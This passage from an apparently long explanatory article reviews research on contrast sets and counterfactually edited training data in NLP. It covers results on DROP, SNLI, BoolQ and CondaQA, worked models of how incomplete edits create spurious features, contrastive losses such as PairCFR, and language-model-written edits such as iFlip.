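| PERSPECTRUM: is an argument for or against a claim? | 90.3 | 85.7 | 78.8 |
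| DROP: questions that need counting or arithmetic | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0 |
| Quoref: questions about who or what a text refers to | 70.5 | 55.4 | 29.9 |
| ROPES: applying a cause and effect to a new situation | 47.7 | 32.5 | 17.6 |
| BoolQ: yes/no questions about a passage | 86.1 | 71.1 | 59.0 |
| MC-TACO: how long, how often or when things happen | 38.0 | 14.0 | 8.0 |

A model can score low on consistency because it makes unrelated mistakes on the original and the edit, or because it tends to give both the same answer. On film reviews, unrelated mistakes would give a consistency of 0.938 × 0.842, or 79%, close to the actual 77.8%. For the parser in the fourth row, they would give 30%, well above the actual 17.3%. Given its three scores, it must have got exactly one sentence right in about 76% of the pairs and neither in about 7%, which fits a parser that defaults to one attachment.

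The largest fall, on DROP, has a more complicated cause. Many of the dataset's questions ask which of two events happened first, and the answer typically follows the order of the paragraph. The researchers broke this link by reordering events or swapping their dates. In a sample of 100 edits, the model scored 47.3 on these and 67.5 on edits that added a step of reasoning. Since the model did best on the edits with the extra step, added difficulty is unlikely to be the main reason for the fall. However, an extra step can make a question harder for anyone, and the researchers didn't test people on DROP.

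The film reviews in the table are the same ones the crowd workers rewrote, but with edits by researchers. In one, a viewer who was "extremely tolerant" and felt "quite sick by the end" became "extremely amused" and "quite happy". BERT scored 84.2% on the researchers' edits. In the earlier study, a BERT classifier with almost the same score on the original reviews scored 88.3% on the crowd workers' edits, so the researchers' edits seem to have been somewhat harder.

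For most datasets, an edit took one to three minutes, so 1,000 edits took 17 to 50 hours. Changing a sentence about a photograph took about 30 seconds, while finding a replacement photograph took two minutes. The 588 film review edits took about 70 hours, including the checks. Sentences for the parser took 10 to 15 minutes each, because the editor had to find a natural phrase that attached to a different word and then redo part of the grammatical analysis.

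Gardner and colleagues describe a consistency score as an upper bound on how well a model's boundary matches the correct one nearby, because a model can pass a contrast set and still have the boundary wrong. Most of their groups contain only one or two edits. A model with 78% consistency on film reviews has the boundary wrong around at least 22% of them, and it would presumably fail on some of the rest if the researchers added a third or fourth edit. They also warn that people who write contrast sets long after a dataset's release may already know which mistakes current models make, which could bias their choice of edits. They would prefer new datasets to be released with contrast sets.

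### Newer models on contrast sets

Models from five years later still failed many of these groups. *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?* (Gill, Ravichander and Marasović, 2025) reports results for o3-mini, a small reasoning model that OpenAI released in January 2025, and Meta's Llama-3.3-70B. On DROP, o3-mini scored 84.3 on the original questions and 53.5% on consistency, while Llama scored 70.9 and 35.5%. The best comparison from 2020 is a model built specifically for DROP, which scored 79.9 and 39.0%.

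They also used CondaQA, a set of questions about passages that contain a negation. Each passage has three edited versions. One rewords the negation, one changes what it applies to, and one removes it. In one original passage, a fire destroys nearly all of a man's possessions except a guitar and a car. In the edited version, only the car survives, and the question is whether he could use his guitar afterwards.

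| Questions answered correctly | People | o3-mini | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original passage | 91.9% | 72.4% | 78.8% |
| Whole group | 81.6% | 45.9% | 48.5% |
| Consistent when the negation is reworded | 93.6% | 69.6% | 76.5% |
| Consistent when it applies to something else | 86.5% | 55.5% | 62.8% |

Scores would drop from the first row to the second even if the edits were no harder than the originals, because anyone who makes mistakes will do worse when four answers have to be right. The last two rows are a better guide. They compare edits that reword a negation, which keep its meaning, with edits that move it to something else, which change what the passage says. People scored 7 points lower on the second kind, and both models, which handled rewording fairly well, scored about 14 points lower.

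OpenAI and Meta have both released stronger models since, so these figures don't show how well the best systems of late 2026 would do. New contrast sets may also be easier if language models write them. Gill and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo write its own versions of the CondaQA and DROP edits. Researchers who compared these with the human edits generally thought GPT-4 Turbo's followed the guidelines better, but the models that Gill and colleagues tested also did better on them. Gill and colleagues think the researchers preferred GPT-4 Turbo's edits because they were simpler, which may also explain the models' better results.

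## Why the rewritten data often failed to improve generalisation

Training on the rewritten sentence pairs helped BERT with other edits from the same project. When researchers tested models on sentences from other sources, they mostly found that the edits helped no more than the same number of ordinary examples.

### Edits against ordinary examples

William Huang, Haokun Liu and Samuel Bowman compared edits with ordinary examples in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*. They trained RoBERTa, a variant of BERT that had learned from more text, on three sets of data. The first was the published set of 8,300 pairs, which combines about 1,700 original pairs (the seeds) with their edits. The second was 8,300 ordinary SNLI pairs, for which they drew five different samples. The third was the seeds alone. They tested the models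 on 20,000 pairs from MultiNLI, which is more varied than SNLI.

Models trained on the seeds and edits did better than models trained on the seeds alone, but no better than models trained on ordinary pairs. The edits helped about as much as 6,600 more ordinary pairs would have.

One possible reason is that a minimal edit repeats most of the original's wording. Huang and colleagues counted the distinct words and word sequences in each set.

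| Length of sequence | 1,700 seeds | 8,300 seeds and edits | 8,300 ordinary pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One word | 3,500 | 4,800 | 6,200 |
| Two words | 13,000 | 21,600 | 30,400 |
| Three words | 19,900 | 36,300 | 52,300 |
| Four words | 21,500 | 42,500 | 60,200 |

On average, each edit added about three new four-word sequences to the seeds. Expanding the ordinary set from 1,700 to 8,300 pairs added nearly six per extra pair. However, the edited set matched the ordinary one on MultiNLI with 30% fewer sequences, so variety of wording can't be all that matters. Perhaps the contrast between an original and its edit made up for some of the missing variety.

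The researchers also tested the models on two collections of difficult items, sorted into ten categories such as antonyms, numbers and spelling errors. In most categories, the edited and ordinary sets gave similar results. But on negation, models trained on seeds and edits did worse than models trained on ordinary pairs, and even worse than models trained on the seeds alone. The negation items are MultiNLI pairs with the phrase "and false is not true" added to the hypothesis. The phrase doesn't change the label, but it contains a negation, and negations often appear with the contradiction label in SNLI. Huang and colleagues suspect that the edits strengthened this link.

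### Whether an edit costs less than a new example

If edits cost less than new examples, they would still be worth collecting at equal accuracy. Khashabi, Khot and Sabharwal (2020) made this argument in *More Bang for Your Buck*, using the yes/no questions of BoolQ. They asked workers to flip the answer to a question by adding or removing up to four words, and to keep trying until a trained model was unsure of the answer. For example, the answer to "Will there be a season 4 of da vinci's demons?" is no, while the answer to "Was there a season 3 of da vinci's demons?" is yes. Other workers then answered the new questions, and the researchers dropped those without a clear majority. The resulting dataset had 17,323 questions in 4,064 groups.

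Suppose a new question costs 1 unit and an edit costs r. A group of c questions, one new and the rest edits, then costs 1 + (c − 1)r. With groups of four and a budget of 1,500 units, a researcher could buy the following:

| Cost of an edit (r) | Groups | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 375 | 1,500 |
| 0.6 | 536 | 2,143 |
| 1/3 | 750 | 3,000 |

Khashabi and colleagues found little difference in accuracy at r = 1, where an edit costs as much as a new question. At 0.6 or below, groups of edited questions gave better results. With r at a third, they estimate gains of about 10% on the BoolQ contrast set and 5% on questions from another dataset, MultiRC. These tests have only 339 and 260 questions, so the gain on MultiRC is about a dozen questions. In this experiment, an edit was about as useful for training as a new question, and edits helped because they were cheap enough to allow a larger training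 set.

The researchers paid $0.20 per question for their edited set. They got the ratio of a third by assuming that a BoolQ question had cost $0.60, because they didn't know the actual price. Kaushik and colleagues paid $0.65 for each revision, which is more than the assumed price of a new question, though the work was different.

Bowman, Palomaki and colleagues (2020) instead measured annotation time in *New Protocols and Negative Results for Textual Entailment Data Collection*. Their 19 professional annotators wrote NLI hypotheses. In the standard method, also used for SNLI, annotators read a premise and filled three empty boxes, one for each label. In two other versions, the boxes already contained editable text, either a copy of the premise or a similar sentence from Wikipedia. Every version took three to four minutes per premise. Presumably annotators spend most of that time thinking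 of suitable sentences, so typing less saves them little.

Based on this result, Huang and colleagues assumed that edits and new examples take about equally long, and they saw no obvious value in paying crowd workers for edits as training data under the methods of the time. But the annotators had turned one text into three labelled sentences, which is a different task from editing a finished question to change its answer. We can't infer what an edit would cost on another task from either the assumed price or the measured time.

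The cost also matters less when examples are scarce, as in a language with few written texts. Khashabi and colleagues tested a similar case by fixing the number of groups at 1,000 and allowing up to three edits in each. Accuracy rose as the groups grew, so someone who can't get more originals can still benefit from editing the ones they have.

Bowman and colleagues also tested how useful the new NLI data was for other tasks. For each method, they trained RoBERTa on 8,500 pairs, trained it further on eight other language tasks, and averaged the scores. The average was 72.2 with the standard method, 69.6 with edited copies of the premise and 70.3 with edited Wikipedia sentences, compared with 67.3 with no NLI training. With another model, XLNet, the standard method led by less than a point. The researchers think that starting with an empty text box, as in the standard method, encourages annotators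 to be more creative.

They had also tried a method closer to a near miss. The annotator saw two similar premises and wrote one sentence that was true only of the first and another that was false only of the first. RoBERTa's average with this method was 69.2, the lowest of the five. But the training data left out the second premise, so it didn't include the contrast the annotators had worked from. The data also had only two labels, because the researchers couldn't find an intuitive way to collect neutral examples.

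### How an unedited feature comes to look spurious

Joshi and He offer a mathematical reason why edits can do harm as well as good. In their model, the label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. A simple version has two robust features, r₁ and r₂, and one spurious feature, s:

r₁ = y√a + noise

r₂ = y√(1 − a) + noise

s = y + noise

Each feature has independent noise with variance 1. The number a is r₁'s share of the squared robust signal. In NLI, r₁ could stand for the verbs and r₂ for the number words. Together, the two robust features are exactly as informative as s, so training on ordinary data does not favour them over s.

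The learner predicts y with a weighted sum of the features and picks the weights that minimise the average squared error. If feature i has the typical value mᵢ when y is +1, this error is

(1 − Σwᵢmᵢ)² + Σwᵢ².

Setting the derivative with respect to each weight to zero gives

wᵢ = mᵢ / (1 + Σmⱼ²).

In ordinary data, the squares of the typical values add up to a + (1 − a) + 1 = 2. The weights on r₁, r₂ and s are therefore √a/3, √(1 − a)/3 and 1/3. If the learner ignored s, the weights would be √a/2, √(1 − a)/2 and 0.

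Now suppose an editor copies every example and rewrites the copy to fit the opposite label. A complete edit changes both robust features to their typical values in the other class and leaves s unchanged. Like the sand in the gull and pigeon photographs, s then no longer helps predict the label, so its best weight is zero. The robust features keep their relation to the label, so the learner arrives at the ideal weights.

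An incomplete edit changes only r₁, so in the copies r₂ still has the sign of the old label, just as s does. A more thorough edit would have changed r₂ too, but the data don't show this, so the learner gives both r₂ and s a weight of zero. Only r₁ has a nonzero weight, √a/(1 + a).

To compare this with training on ordinary data, suppose that s is pure noise at test time. Joshi and He measure a learner's error as the average squared difference between its prediction and the ideal learner's. The ideal prediction is R/2, where R = √a·r₁ + √(1 − a)·r₂. The learner trained on ordinary data predicts R/3 + s/3, which differs from the ideal by R/6 − s/3. Since R² averages 2 and s² averages 1, the error is 2/36 + 1/9 = 1/6.

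After incomplete edits, the difference is R/2 − √a·r₁/(1 + a). The square of √a·r₁ averages a(1 + a), and its product with R averages 2a. The error is therefore

1/2 + a/(1 + a) − 2a/(1 + a) = (1 − a) / (2(1 + a)).

| Share of the robust signal that editors change (a) | Error after edits | Error with ordinary data |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| 0.8 | 0.06 | 0.17 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.17 |

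If the editors change only a fifth of the robust signal, the error is twice what it would have been without their edits. The edits reduce the error only if they change more than half of the signal.

Joshi and He give a different break-even point, about 0.767. In their appendix, the last term of the sum is −a instead of −2a/(1 + a), because they treat r₁ and r₂ as uncorrelated at that step. The two features are independent for a given label, but both depend on the label, so they are positively correlated across all the examples. Including this correlation moves the break-even point to 0.5. In both calculations, incomplete edits do harm when a is below 0.5.

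The break-even point also depends on how strong the spurious feature was. If s has a typical value of √t instead of 1, the error with ordinary data is t/(2(2 + t)), and incomplete edits do harm if they miss more than t/(1 + t) of the robust signal. With t = ¼, missing a fifth of that signal cancels the benefit. Editors therefore have to be more thorough when the shortcut in the original data is weak, because there is less harm to undo.

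No single editor has to change every robust feature, as long as different editors change different ones. Suppose r₁ and r₂ each carry half the signal. If every edit changes only r₁, the error is 1/6, the same as with no edits. If half the edits change r₁ and the other half change r₂, the same method gives an error of 1/22, because both robust features keep some weight and s gets only a small negative weight.

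This model has unlimited data and gives each feature a single fixed weight, whereas a language model's output can also depend on how words combine. Joshi and He therefore tested whether real edits have the same effect.

### Training on one type of edit

They used linguistic rules to sort the edits that Kaushik and colleagues had collected into six perturbation types. Some edits swap a word for another of the same kind ("swimming" for "running") or replace a phrase without changing the sentence's structure. Others insert words, delete words, change a number or change a negation. The types vary widely in size, with 2,760 phrase replacements but only 344 changes of number and 200 of negation.

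For each of the three largest edit types, Joshi and He trained RoBERTa on 700 seeds and 700 edits of that type. They compared these models with one trained on 1,400 ordinary pairs. The table shows the percentage of test pairs each model labelled correctly, for tests built from each edit type.

| Training data | Word swaps | Insertions | Phrase swaps | Numbers | Negations | Deletions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
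| Ordinary pairs | 75.2 | 74.9 | 76.8 | 74.4 | 69.3 | 65.8 |
| Word swaps | 79.7 | 68.6 | 71.5 | 69.9 | 66.0 | 61.8 |
| Insertions | 67.8 | 79.3 | 70.5 | 66.3 | 55.0 | 69.8 |
| Phrase swaps | 77.1 | 76.4 | 75.3 | 71.3 | 66.8 | 70.2 |

The model trained on insertions got 79.3% of insertions right but only 55.0% of negations, where it scored 14 points below the model trained on ordinary pairs. This may be because an inserted detail often makes an entailed sentence neutral. For example, a premise may entail "the man is digging" but leave open whether he is tall, so "the tall man is digging" is neutral. A model that learned to label sentences with added words as neutral would mislabel a sentence with an added "not", which is usually a contradiction. Training on phrase swaps carried over better to other types of edit, and Joshi and He suggest that this is because replacing a phrase can involve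 many kinds of change.

The negation test has only 80 pairs, so a 14-point difference is about 11 pairs. When the researchers repeated the experiment with five different samples of the data, models trained on insertions again did badly on negations, scoring 57.8% compared with 66.8% for models trained on ordinary pairs. But models trained on word swaps and phrase swaps now had higher average scores than those trained on ordinary pairs on all six tests. The evidence that editing one feature can hurt performance on others is therefore strong only for insertions. Both runs support the milder claim that training on one type of edit helps most on tests of the same type, at least for insertions and word swaps.

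Mixing in more ordinary data also seems to prevent the harm. In another experiment, Joshi and He used 7,000 training pairs, of which only a tenth were edits. The model trained with insertions scored 77.3% on negations, the same as the model trained without edits. Presumably, a model can still learn about the features that the editors left alone when it has so many ordinary examples.

They got similar but weaker results on BoolQ, where they replaced 683 of the 9,427 training questions with edits of one type. Training with negations raised accuracy on negations from 62.6% to 72.9% but lowered it slightly on word swaps and phrase swaps. Training with word swaps improved accuracy on every type they tested.

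All these tests consist of edits and their originals from the same two projects. To find out whether varying the types of edit helps with sentences from elsewhere, Joshi and He tested models on MultiNLI. They kept the training set at 1,400 pairs and added one perturbation type at a time, starting with insertions. Accuracy rose with the number of types, and models trained on all of them were more accurate than models trained on ordinary pairs.

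Adding more edited examples helped less than adding more types of edit. The edited set beat ordinary pairs on MultiNLI only up to about 2,000 examples; beyond that, ordinary pairs did better. A new ordinary pair can add a new scene with new robust features, while a new edit often repeats a type of change the data already contains. With BoolQ, adding more edited data lowered scores on MultiRC, possibly because the model fitted the particular edits too closely.

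The size of the training set may help explain why researchers reached different conclusions about the same edits. The type of model matters too. BERT scored 60.2% on MultiNLI after training on the edited set and 59.7% after training on ordinary pairs, which is well within the variation between runs. RoBERTa scored 70.0% with the edited set and 73.8% with ordinary pairs. Joshi and He argue that a better pretrained model can already use robust features that are rare in ordinary data, so it gains less from edits that highlight them. If so, such edits would help the much larger models of 2026 even less, but a comparison of two models from 2018 and 2019 is weak evidence for a trend.

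### How editing strengthened old shortcuts

Editors can also introduce new clues. For example, workers often added "no" to turn an entailment into a contradiction. Joshi and He checked whether the edits had strengthened the link between negation and contradiction.

Most seeds with "no", "not" or "n't" in the hypothesis are contradictions, and the majority is larger when the edits are included. The researchers then tested RoBERTa on pairs where a negation points to the wrong answer. One test used the items with "and false is not true", and the other used MultiNLI pairs that contain a negation but aren't contradictions.

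| Training data | Items with the added phrase | MultiNLI pairs with a misleading negation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs | 57.5% | 63.3% |
| Seeds and edits | 49.6% | 55.7% |

The loss of about eight points on both tests supports what Huang and colleagues suspected. The MultiNLI pairs are the better evidence because people wrote them during ordinary data collection, whereas hardly anyone would add "and false is not true" to a sentence.

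Hypotheses that contain a negation can reveal more about the label after rewriting even if the hypotheses as a whole reveal less, because most hypotheses contain no negation. This is consistent with the earlier finding that a classifier trained only on rewritten pairs can't guess the label from the hypothesis.

The edits also raised the share of entailments among pairs where over 90% of the hypothesis's words appear in the premise. A model can exploit this link between shared words and entailment by answering "entailment" whenever the sentences look alike. On HANS, a challenge set containing pairs with shared words but no entailment, models trained on edited and on ordinary data both scored below 10%. Both kinds of model therefore rely on shared words, but the test is too hard to reveal whether the edits made this worse.

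Editing doesn't have to strengthen such clues. When annotators in Bowman and colleagues' study edited copies of the premise, the link between negation and contradiction almost disappeared. A classifier that read only the hypothesis scored 40.4% on these pairs, compared with 57.9% on pairs from the standard method. The annotators made all three sentences from the same starting text, and the researchers gave them regular feedback to discourage habits that could reveal the label. Yet this data helped RoBERTa less with other tasks, so removing a shortcut did not by itself make the data more useful.

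### Editors who guess the context

An editor can also miss a possibility because another one is more likely. Mouli, Zhou and Ribeiro (2022), in *Bias Challenges in Counterfactual Data Augmentation*, study edits that change only a spurious feature and keep the label, which are meant to teach a model to ignore that feature. They prove that when the editor misses a possibility in this way, the model can still depend on a spurious feature.

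In their example, a model has to predict whether a product review is helpful. Whether the reviewer liked the product is irrelevant to the label, but it affects the tone of the review. Nine out of ten reviewers are straightforward and use a positive tone for products they like and a negative tone for those they dislike. The rest are sarcastic and use a positive tone for products they dislike and a neutral tone for those they like.

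An editor who receives a positive review labelled "helpful" will assume that the writer liked the product, which is true 90% of the time. The editor writes a negative version and keeps the label. But the writer may have disliked the product and been sarcastic, and would have used a neutral tone if they had liked it. The model learns from the edited reviews to treat positive and negative reviews alike, but it may still treat neutral ones differently because the editor never considers this possibility.

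The example works only if the training data contains no neutral reviews. An editor given one would know that the writer was being sarcastic and liked the product, and would write a positive version, connecting neutral reviews to the others.

Mouli and colleagues also give a numerical example that holds even if the editor sees every possible input. The input is X = Z + 2U, where the spurious feature Z is −1 or 1 with equal probability, and U is −1, 0 or 1 with probabilities 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4. X can then be −3, −1, 1 or 3. To edit an input, the editor has to work out U and then switch Z.

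When X is 1, either Z is 1 and U is 0, or Z is −1 and U is 1. The second is twice as likely, so the editor assumes it and switches Z to 1, which changes X to 3. By the same reasoning, the editor changes an X of −1 to −3. The inputs 3 and −3 each have only one explanation, and editing them gives 1 and −1. The edits therefore pair 1 with 3 and −1 with −3, but never connect the two pairs.

| | Inputs that the model learns to treat alike |
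|---|---|
| The editor considers only the likeliest explanation | 1 and 3; −1 and −3 |
| The editor considers every explanation | −3, −1, 1 and 3 |

A model trained on the guessed edits can still give different outputs for −1 and 1, even though a fifth of the time U is 0 and those two inputs differ only in the spurious feature.

The general proof starts from the fact that the edits that fit the most likely explanation are always among those that fit some possible explanation. Guessing can therefore never make a model ignore more than considering every explanation would. The numerical case completes the proof by showing that guessing can make it ignore less. Hiring more editors wouldn't help if they all made the same guess, so Mouli and colleagues suggest giving editors different contexts, for example by asking some to assume that a positive review is sarcastic.

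## Later attempts with new training losses and machine-written examples

Training on edited pairs can lead a model to ignore the words that editors left unchanged, even when those words matter. Some researchers have tried to prevent this by changing the loss, the measure of error that training reduces. Others have had language models write the edits, hoping for edits that are more varied and cheaper than those from crowd workers.

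### Losses that use the unedited words

Fan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Unlock the Potential of Counterfactually-Augmented Data in Out-Of-Distribution Generalization*, call the problem myopia. They measure it by the cosine of the angle between a classifier's weights and the ideal weights, which is 1 when the two point in the same direction. Let E be the squared strength of the robust features that editors change, U that of the robust features they leave alone, and R that of the spurious features. The cosines are then

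originals only: 1 / √(1 + R/(E + U))

originals and edits: 1 / √(1 + U/E).

If the robust features together are as strong as the spurious ones, the edits help only when E is greater than U. The corrected version of Joshi and He's calculation has the same break-even point.

At that point both cosines are 0.71, but the first classifier relies on spurious features, while the second ignores robust features that were not edited. Adding a third of the first classifier's weights to two thirds of the second's gives a cosine of 0.82. Fan and colleagues conclude that the originals contain information that training on pairs hides, and they add two terms to the usual loss to recover it.

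The first term treats the originals and the edits as separate environments. It penalises a classifier if scaling its outputs up or down would reduce its error in either one. If a classifier relies on a word like "horror", no single scale minimises its error in both, because the word's link to the label changes in the edits. The term therefore favours features that are equally reliable in both environments. The second term splits the model's numerical representation of a text into a part that affects the label and a remainder. It rewards the model for giving an original and its edit the same remainder.

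With both terms, RoBERTa's average accuracy on reviews from three other sources rose from 91.6% to 93.0%, and its accuracy on MultiNLI from 71.0% to 72.7%. BERT gained 1.7 and 1.2 points. These comparisons use the same edited data with and without the extra terms, so they don't show whether the edits beat ordinary examples. The team's two papers differ on that question. In the shorter conference version, *Improving the Out-of-Distribution Generalization Capability of Language Models* (2023), edited data did not always beat the same amount of ordinary data. In the extended version, it generally did, except with a small recurrent network on sentence pairs.

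Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *PairCFR*, use a contrastive loss, which compares the representations of whole texts. They put each original in the same training batch as its edits. For a text i and another text p with the same label, the loss is

−log [ e^(s_ip/τ) / (e^(s_ip/τ) + Σ e^(s_in/τ)) ],

where s is the cosine similarity of two representations, τ is a constant, and the sum covers every text n in the batch with a different label, including i's own edit. They average this over all the texts with i's label and combine it with the usual classification loss. The contrastive loss rewards the model for placing texts with the same label close together and texts with different labels far apart.

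Suppose τ is 0.5 and a review has a similarity of 0.8 to another review with its label, 0.9 to its own edit, and 0.2 to an unrelated review with the opposite label. The loss is 0.93. If training reduces the similarity to the edit to 0.2, the loss falls to 0.47. The loss pushes a text away with a force proportional to e^(s/τ), so at the start the edit receives 80% of the push. If the batch held twenty such unrelated reviews instead of one, the edit would receive only 17%. This fits the finding that accuracy rose with batch size at first and then levelled off or fell slightly. Qiu and colleagues think that very large batches dilute the information in the edits.

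A model can tell a review from its edited version by the edited words alone. An unrelated review differs in almost every word, so learning to separate the two involves the rest of the text as well. Qiu and colleagues offer a proof that, for this reason, the contrastive loss makes a model use more features. But the proof doesn't distinguish unedited words that matter from those that don't, such as genre words, so the method has to be judged by tests on other data.

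The table shows average accuracy on four collections of reviews and posts and on five NLI tests, all from outside the training data. The methods without edits had the same number of training examples as the others.

| Training | BERT, reviews | RoBERTa, reviews | BERT, NLI | RoBERTa, NLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary data | 85.4 | 87.1 | 52.4 | 64.7 |
| Ordinary data and paraphrases, with a contrastive loss | 85.8 | 89.3 | 52.4 | 65.9 |
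| Edited pairs, usual loss | 86.3 | 87.7 | 52.7 | 63.8 |
| Edited pairs, Fan and colleagues' terms | 86.3 | 89.0 | 54.8 | 64.7 |
| Edited pairs, PairCFR | 87.7 | 89.9 | 55.6 | 66.8 |

PairCFR did best in every column. With RoBERTa, more than half of its advantage over ordinary training also appears in the second row, which uses label-preserving paraphrases instead of counterfactual edits. Some of the improvement therefore comes from the loss itself. With BERT, the second row is hardly better than the first, so the edits seem to matter more. This agrees with Joshi and He's view that a better pretrained model gains less from counterfactual edits.

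The new loss also reversed the drop in performance on negation. On a test of misleading negations, RoBERTa scored 52.5% after ordinary training, 45.8% after training on edited pairs with the usual loss, and 55.2% with PairCFR.

In another experiment, Qiu and colleagues trained T5, a language model from Google, on 8,300 original and edited pairs. It averaged 64.5% on the five NLI tests, compared with 61.2% after training on 20,000 ordinary pairs. Most of that difference comes from one test, built to catch models that rely on shared words, where T5 scored 67.1% after training on the set with edited pairs and 52.9% after training on the ordinary pairs. On the two parts of MultiNLI, the gains were only 1.5 and 0.2 points.

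The contrastive loss worked better when the researchers left neutral sentence pairs out of it, with BERT's average rising from 53.9% to 55.6%. The loss pulls examples with the same label together, but two neutral pairs may have nothing in common except that neither premise entails or contradicts its hypothesis.

### Letting a language model write the edits

To replace human editors, a program must generate candidate edits, filter out the bad ones and label the rest. Labeling causes the most problems, because a program used to write a negative review may produce one that isn't negative.

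*NeuroCounterfactuals* is an early example, with almost no filtering. The researchers extracted the main concepts, mostly nouns, from a sentence in a film review. They then used a version of GPT-2 fine-tuned on sentences with the opposite sentiment to generate a new sentence, with a penalty for omitting any of those concepts. They gave the new sentence the intended label. These edits are much looser than the crowd workers' because everything except the extracted concepts can change.

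In one original review, the reviewer "unfortunately" had to rent a Dreamcast, a games console, to play a game, but can't wait to buy the game for another console. An automatic method that makes minimal edits changed "unfortunately" to "fortunately", which left the review positive. The looser method, which could change more of the sentence, rewrote the verdict to say that the reviewer can't recommend the game.

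The researchers compared several kinds of edit by adding 2,203 of each to 8,173 original sentences and training RoBERTa on the result.

| Added edits | Twitter | Yelp | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.9% | 94.7% | 90.4% |
| Minimal, automatic (words replaced by their opposites) | 77.6% | 94.2% | 91.0% |
| Looser, automatic | 78.7% | 94.8% | 91.9% |
| Human | 80.3% | 94.5% | 91.9% |

The looser edits beat the minimal automatic ones on all three tests and matched or beat the human ones on two. But the researchers didn't try adding 2,203 ordinary sentences, so part of the gain over the first row could come from having more data.

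Looser rewrites are not always better, either. When the researchers had several rewrites of each sentence, those closest to the original gave better results on Twitter and Amazon than those furthest from it. Without the required concepts, the model in effect wrote unrelated sentences with the opposite sentiment, which helped less on almost every test.

The researchers also checked 50 of the rewrites and found that only about half had changed the sentiment. If that holds for all 2,203, about a tenth of the training set had a wrong or doubtful label. The rewrites still helped, perhaps because the training set had almost four times as many original sentences, which were correctly labeled.

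### Topics and sentence pairs in six languages

By 2026, researchers could ask a general-purpose language model to edit examples. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages*, did this in English, Arabic, German, Spanish, Hindi and Swahili with Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma3-27B and Llama3.3-70B. Each model had to find the words that determined the label, generate replacements that would change it, and insert them. The researchers used the edited examples to train a multilingual version of BERT on two tasks, NLI and sorting sentences into seven topics such as sports, travel and health.

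They tested the classifiers on ordinary items and on edits made by people. The table gives the accuracy in English of classifiers trained on English data.

| Source of added edits | NLI, ordinary | NLI, human edits | Topics, ordinary | Topics, human edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.7% | 38% | 83.8% | 68% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 69.9% | 26% | 82.8% | 82% |
| Gemma3-27B | 71.7% | 34% | 85.9% | 86% |
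| Llama3.3-70B | 70.9% | 34% | 83.8% | 82% |

On human edits, the added data raised topic accuracy by 14 to 18 points but lowered NLI accuracy by 4 to 12. When the researchers trained on all six languages, topic accuracy in English rose by 2 to 6 points, while NLI accuracy fell with edits from two of the models and stayed the same with edits from the third. Across all languages and both kinds of training, topic accuracy on human edits rose in 26 of 36 comparisons and fell in seven.

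The evidence of harm on NLI is weaker than it looks. Guessing among three labels gives about 33%, so the classifier was close to guessing on these edits before the researchers added any data. All the scores on human edits are even-numbered percentages, which suggests that each test had 50 items. If so, a fall from 38% to 34% is only two items, while the gain on topics is seven to nine. The gain is more convincing because it is larger and appears with all three models. But adding an edit of every original doubled the training set, and Wang and colleagues made no comparison with the same amount of ordinary data, so some of the gain may have come from having more examples of any kind.

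Topic classification may suit this method because the label depends mostly on what a single sentence is about. In the prompt's example, an athlete who "set a new record in the marathon" becomes a patient who "showed improvement in the rehabilitation", which changes the topic from sports to health. For NLI, the model has to change how one sentence relates to another. The English edits changed a BERT classifier's answer in 87% to 92% of cases for topic classification, but in 43% to 51% for NLI.

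The prompt for NLI may have made this worse. Its only worked example pairs the premise "A woman is talking to a man" with a hypothesis about a brown-haired woman and a man with a backpack, and labels the pair as entailment. It then changes "man" to "student" to make the pair neutral. But the premise mentions neither brown hair nor a backpack, so by the usual definition the pair was already neutral. The models therefore had to learn how to make label-changing edits from an edit that leaves the correct label unchanged.

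Wang and colleagues found other errors too. Some edits were copies of the original, and some were in the wrong language. Others added a "not" that failed to produce the intended label, or contradicted themselves. In a small NLI experiment, removing the copies and the texts in the wrong language raised accuracy by 0.2 points in English, 0.4 in Arabic, 0.7 in German and 1.2 in Spanish. (The paper also gives gains of over two points for Hindi and Swahili, but the starting scores for those languages match its topic results, not its NLI results.)

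### Revising an edit until the classifier changes its answer

*Iterative Feedback-driven Counterfactual Example Refinement* (Wang, Wang and Feldhus, 2026) describes iFlip, which has a language model revise its work to try to get more usable edits. The model rewrites a text to fit a target label, and a classifier labels the result. If the classifier gives a different label, the language model receives feedback and tries again, up to a fixed number of times. The feedback can be the classifier's confidence, a list of the words that most influenced the classifier, or the language model's own written criticism of its edit.

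iFlip, with Llama3.3-70B editing the text in response to written criticism, changed more of a BERT classifier's answers than the best of three earlier methods did.

| Texts | Best earlier method | iFlip |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 92.4% | 99.6% |
| News topics | 63.6% | 90.0% |
| NLI, edited premises | 40.2% | 56.6% |
| NLI, edited hypotheses | 53.4% | 68.0% |

Stopping at the first success mattered because further revisions sometimes undid it. The researchers report that adding iFlip's edits to the training data improved accuracy on both the original tests and human-edited ones, and that better edits brought larger gains. Both kinds of test are close to the training data, so they are weaker evidence of generalisation than reviews from another website would be.

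iFlip's weak point is its check, which accepts any edit that makes the classifier give the target label, whether or not that label is correct. If the classifier is wrong, the accepted text is an adversarial example, and the next model learns the same mistake from its new label. Repeated attempts increase this risk. If the classifier wrongly accepts 10% of edits that don't change the correct label, and its errors are independent, it will accept at least one of six such edits (a first attempt and five revisions) 47% of the time. The multilingual study had the same problem with topics, where edits often changed the classifier's answer but not the correct label. Crowd workers can check labels without relying on the classifier, as in the data of Kaushik and colleagues.

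### Non-examples without a usable label

All these methods use the label in the loss, even if the label is sometimes wrong. In ordinary text, a non-example may be labeled only in words, such as a warning not to use the code that follows. In a single-author study from December 2025, language models trained on code framed as a warning reproduced it in 76.7% of their outputs, compared with 83.3% after training on the code directly and 16.7% at baseline. These percentages match 23, 25 and 5 outputs out of 30. If the samples were that small, the two kinds of training differ by only two outputs, but both are far above the baseline.

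The training method can explain this result. Training raises the probability of each word in a text, given the words before it. When a warning comes before code, training still makes the code more probable. A model could learn to produce the code only after a warning, but training on this text doesn't penalize it for producing the code elsewhere.

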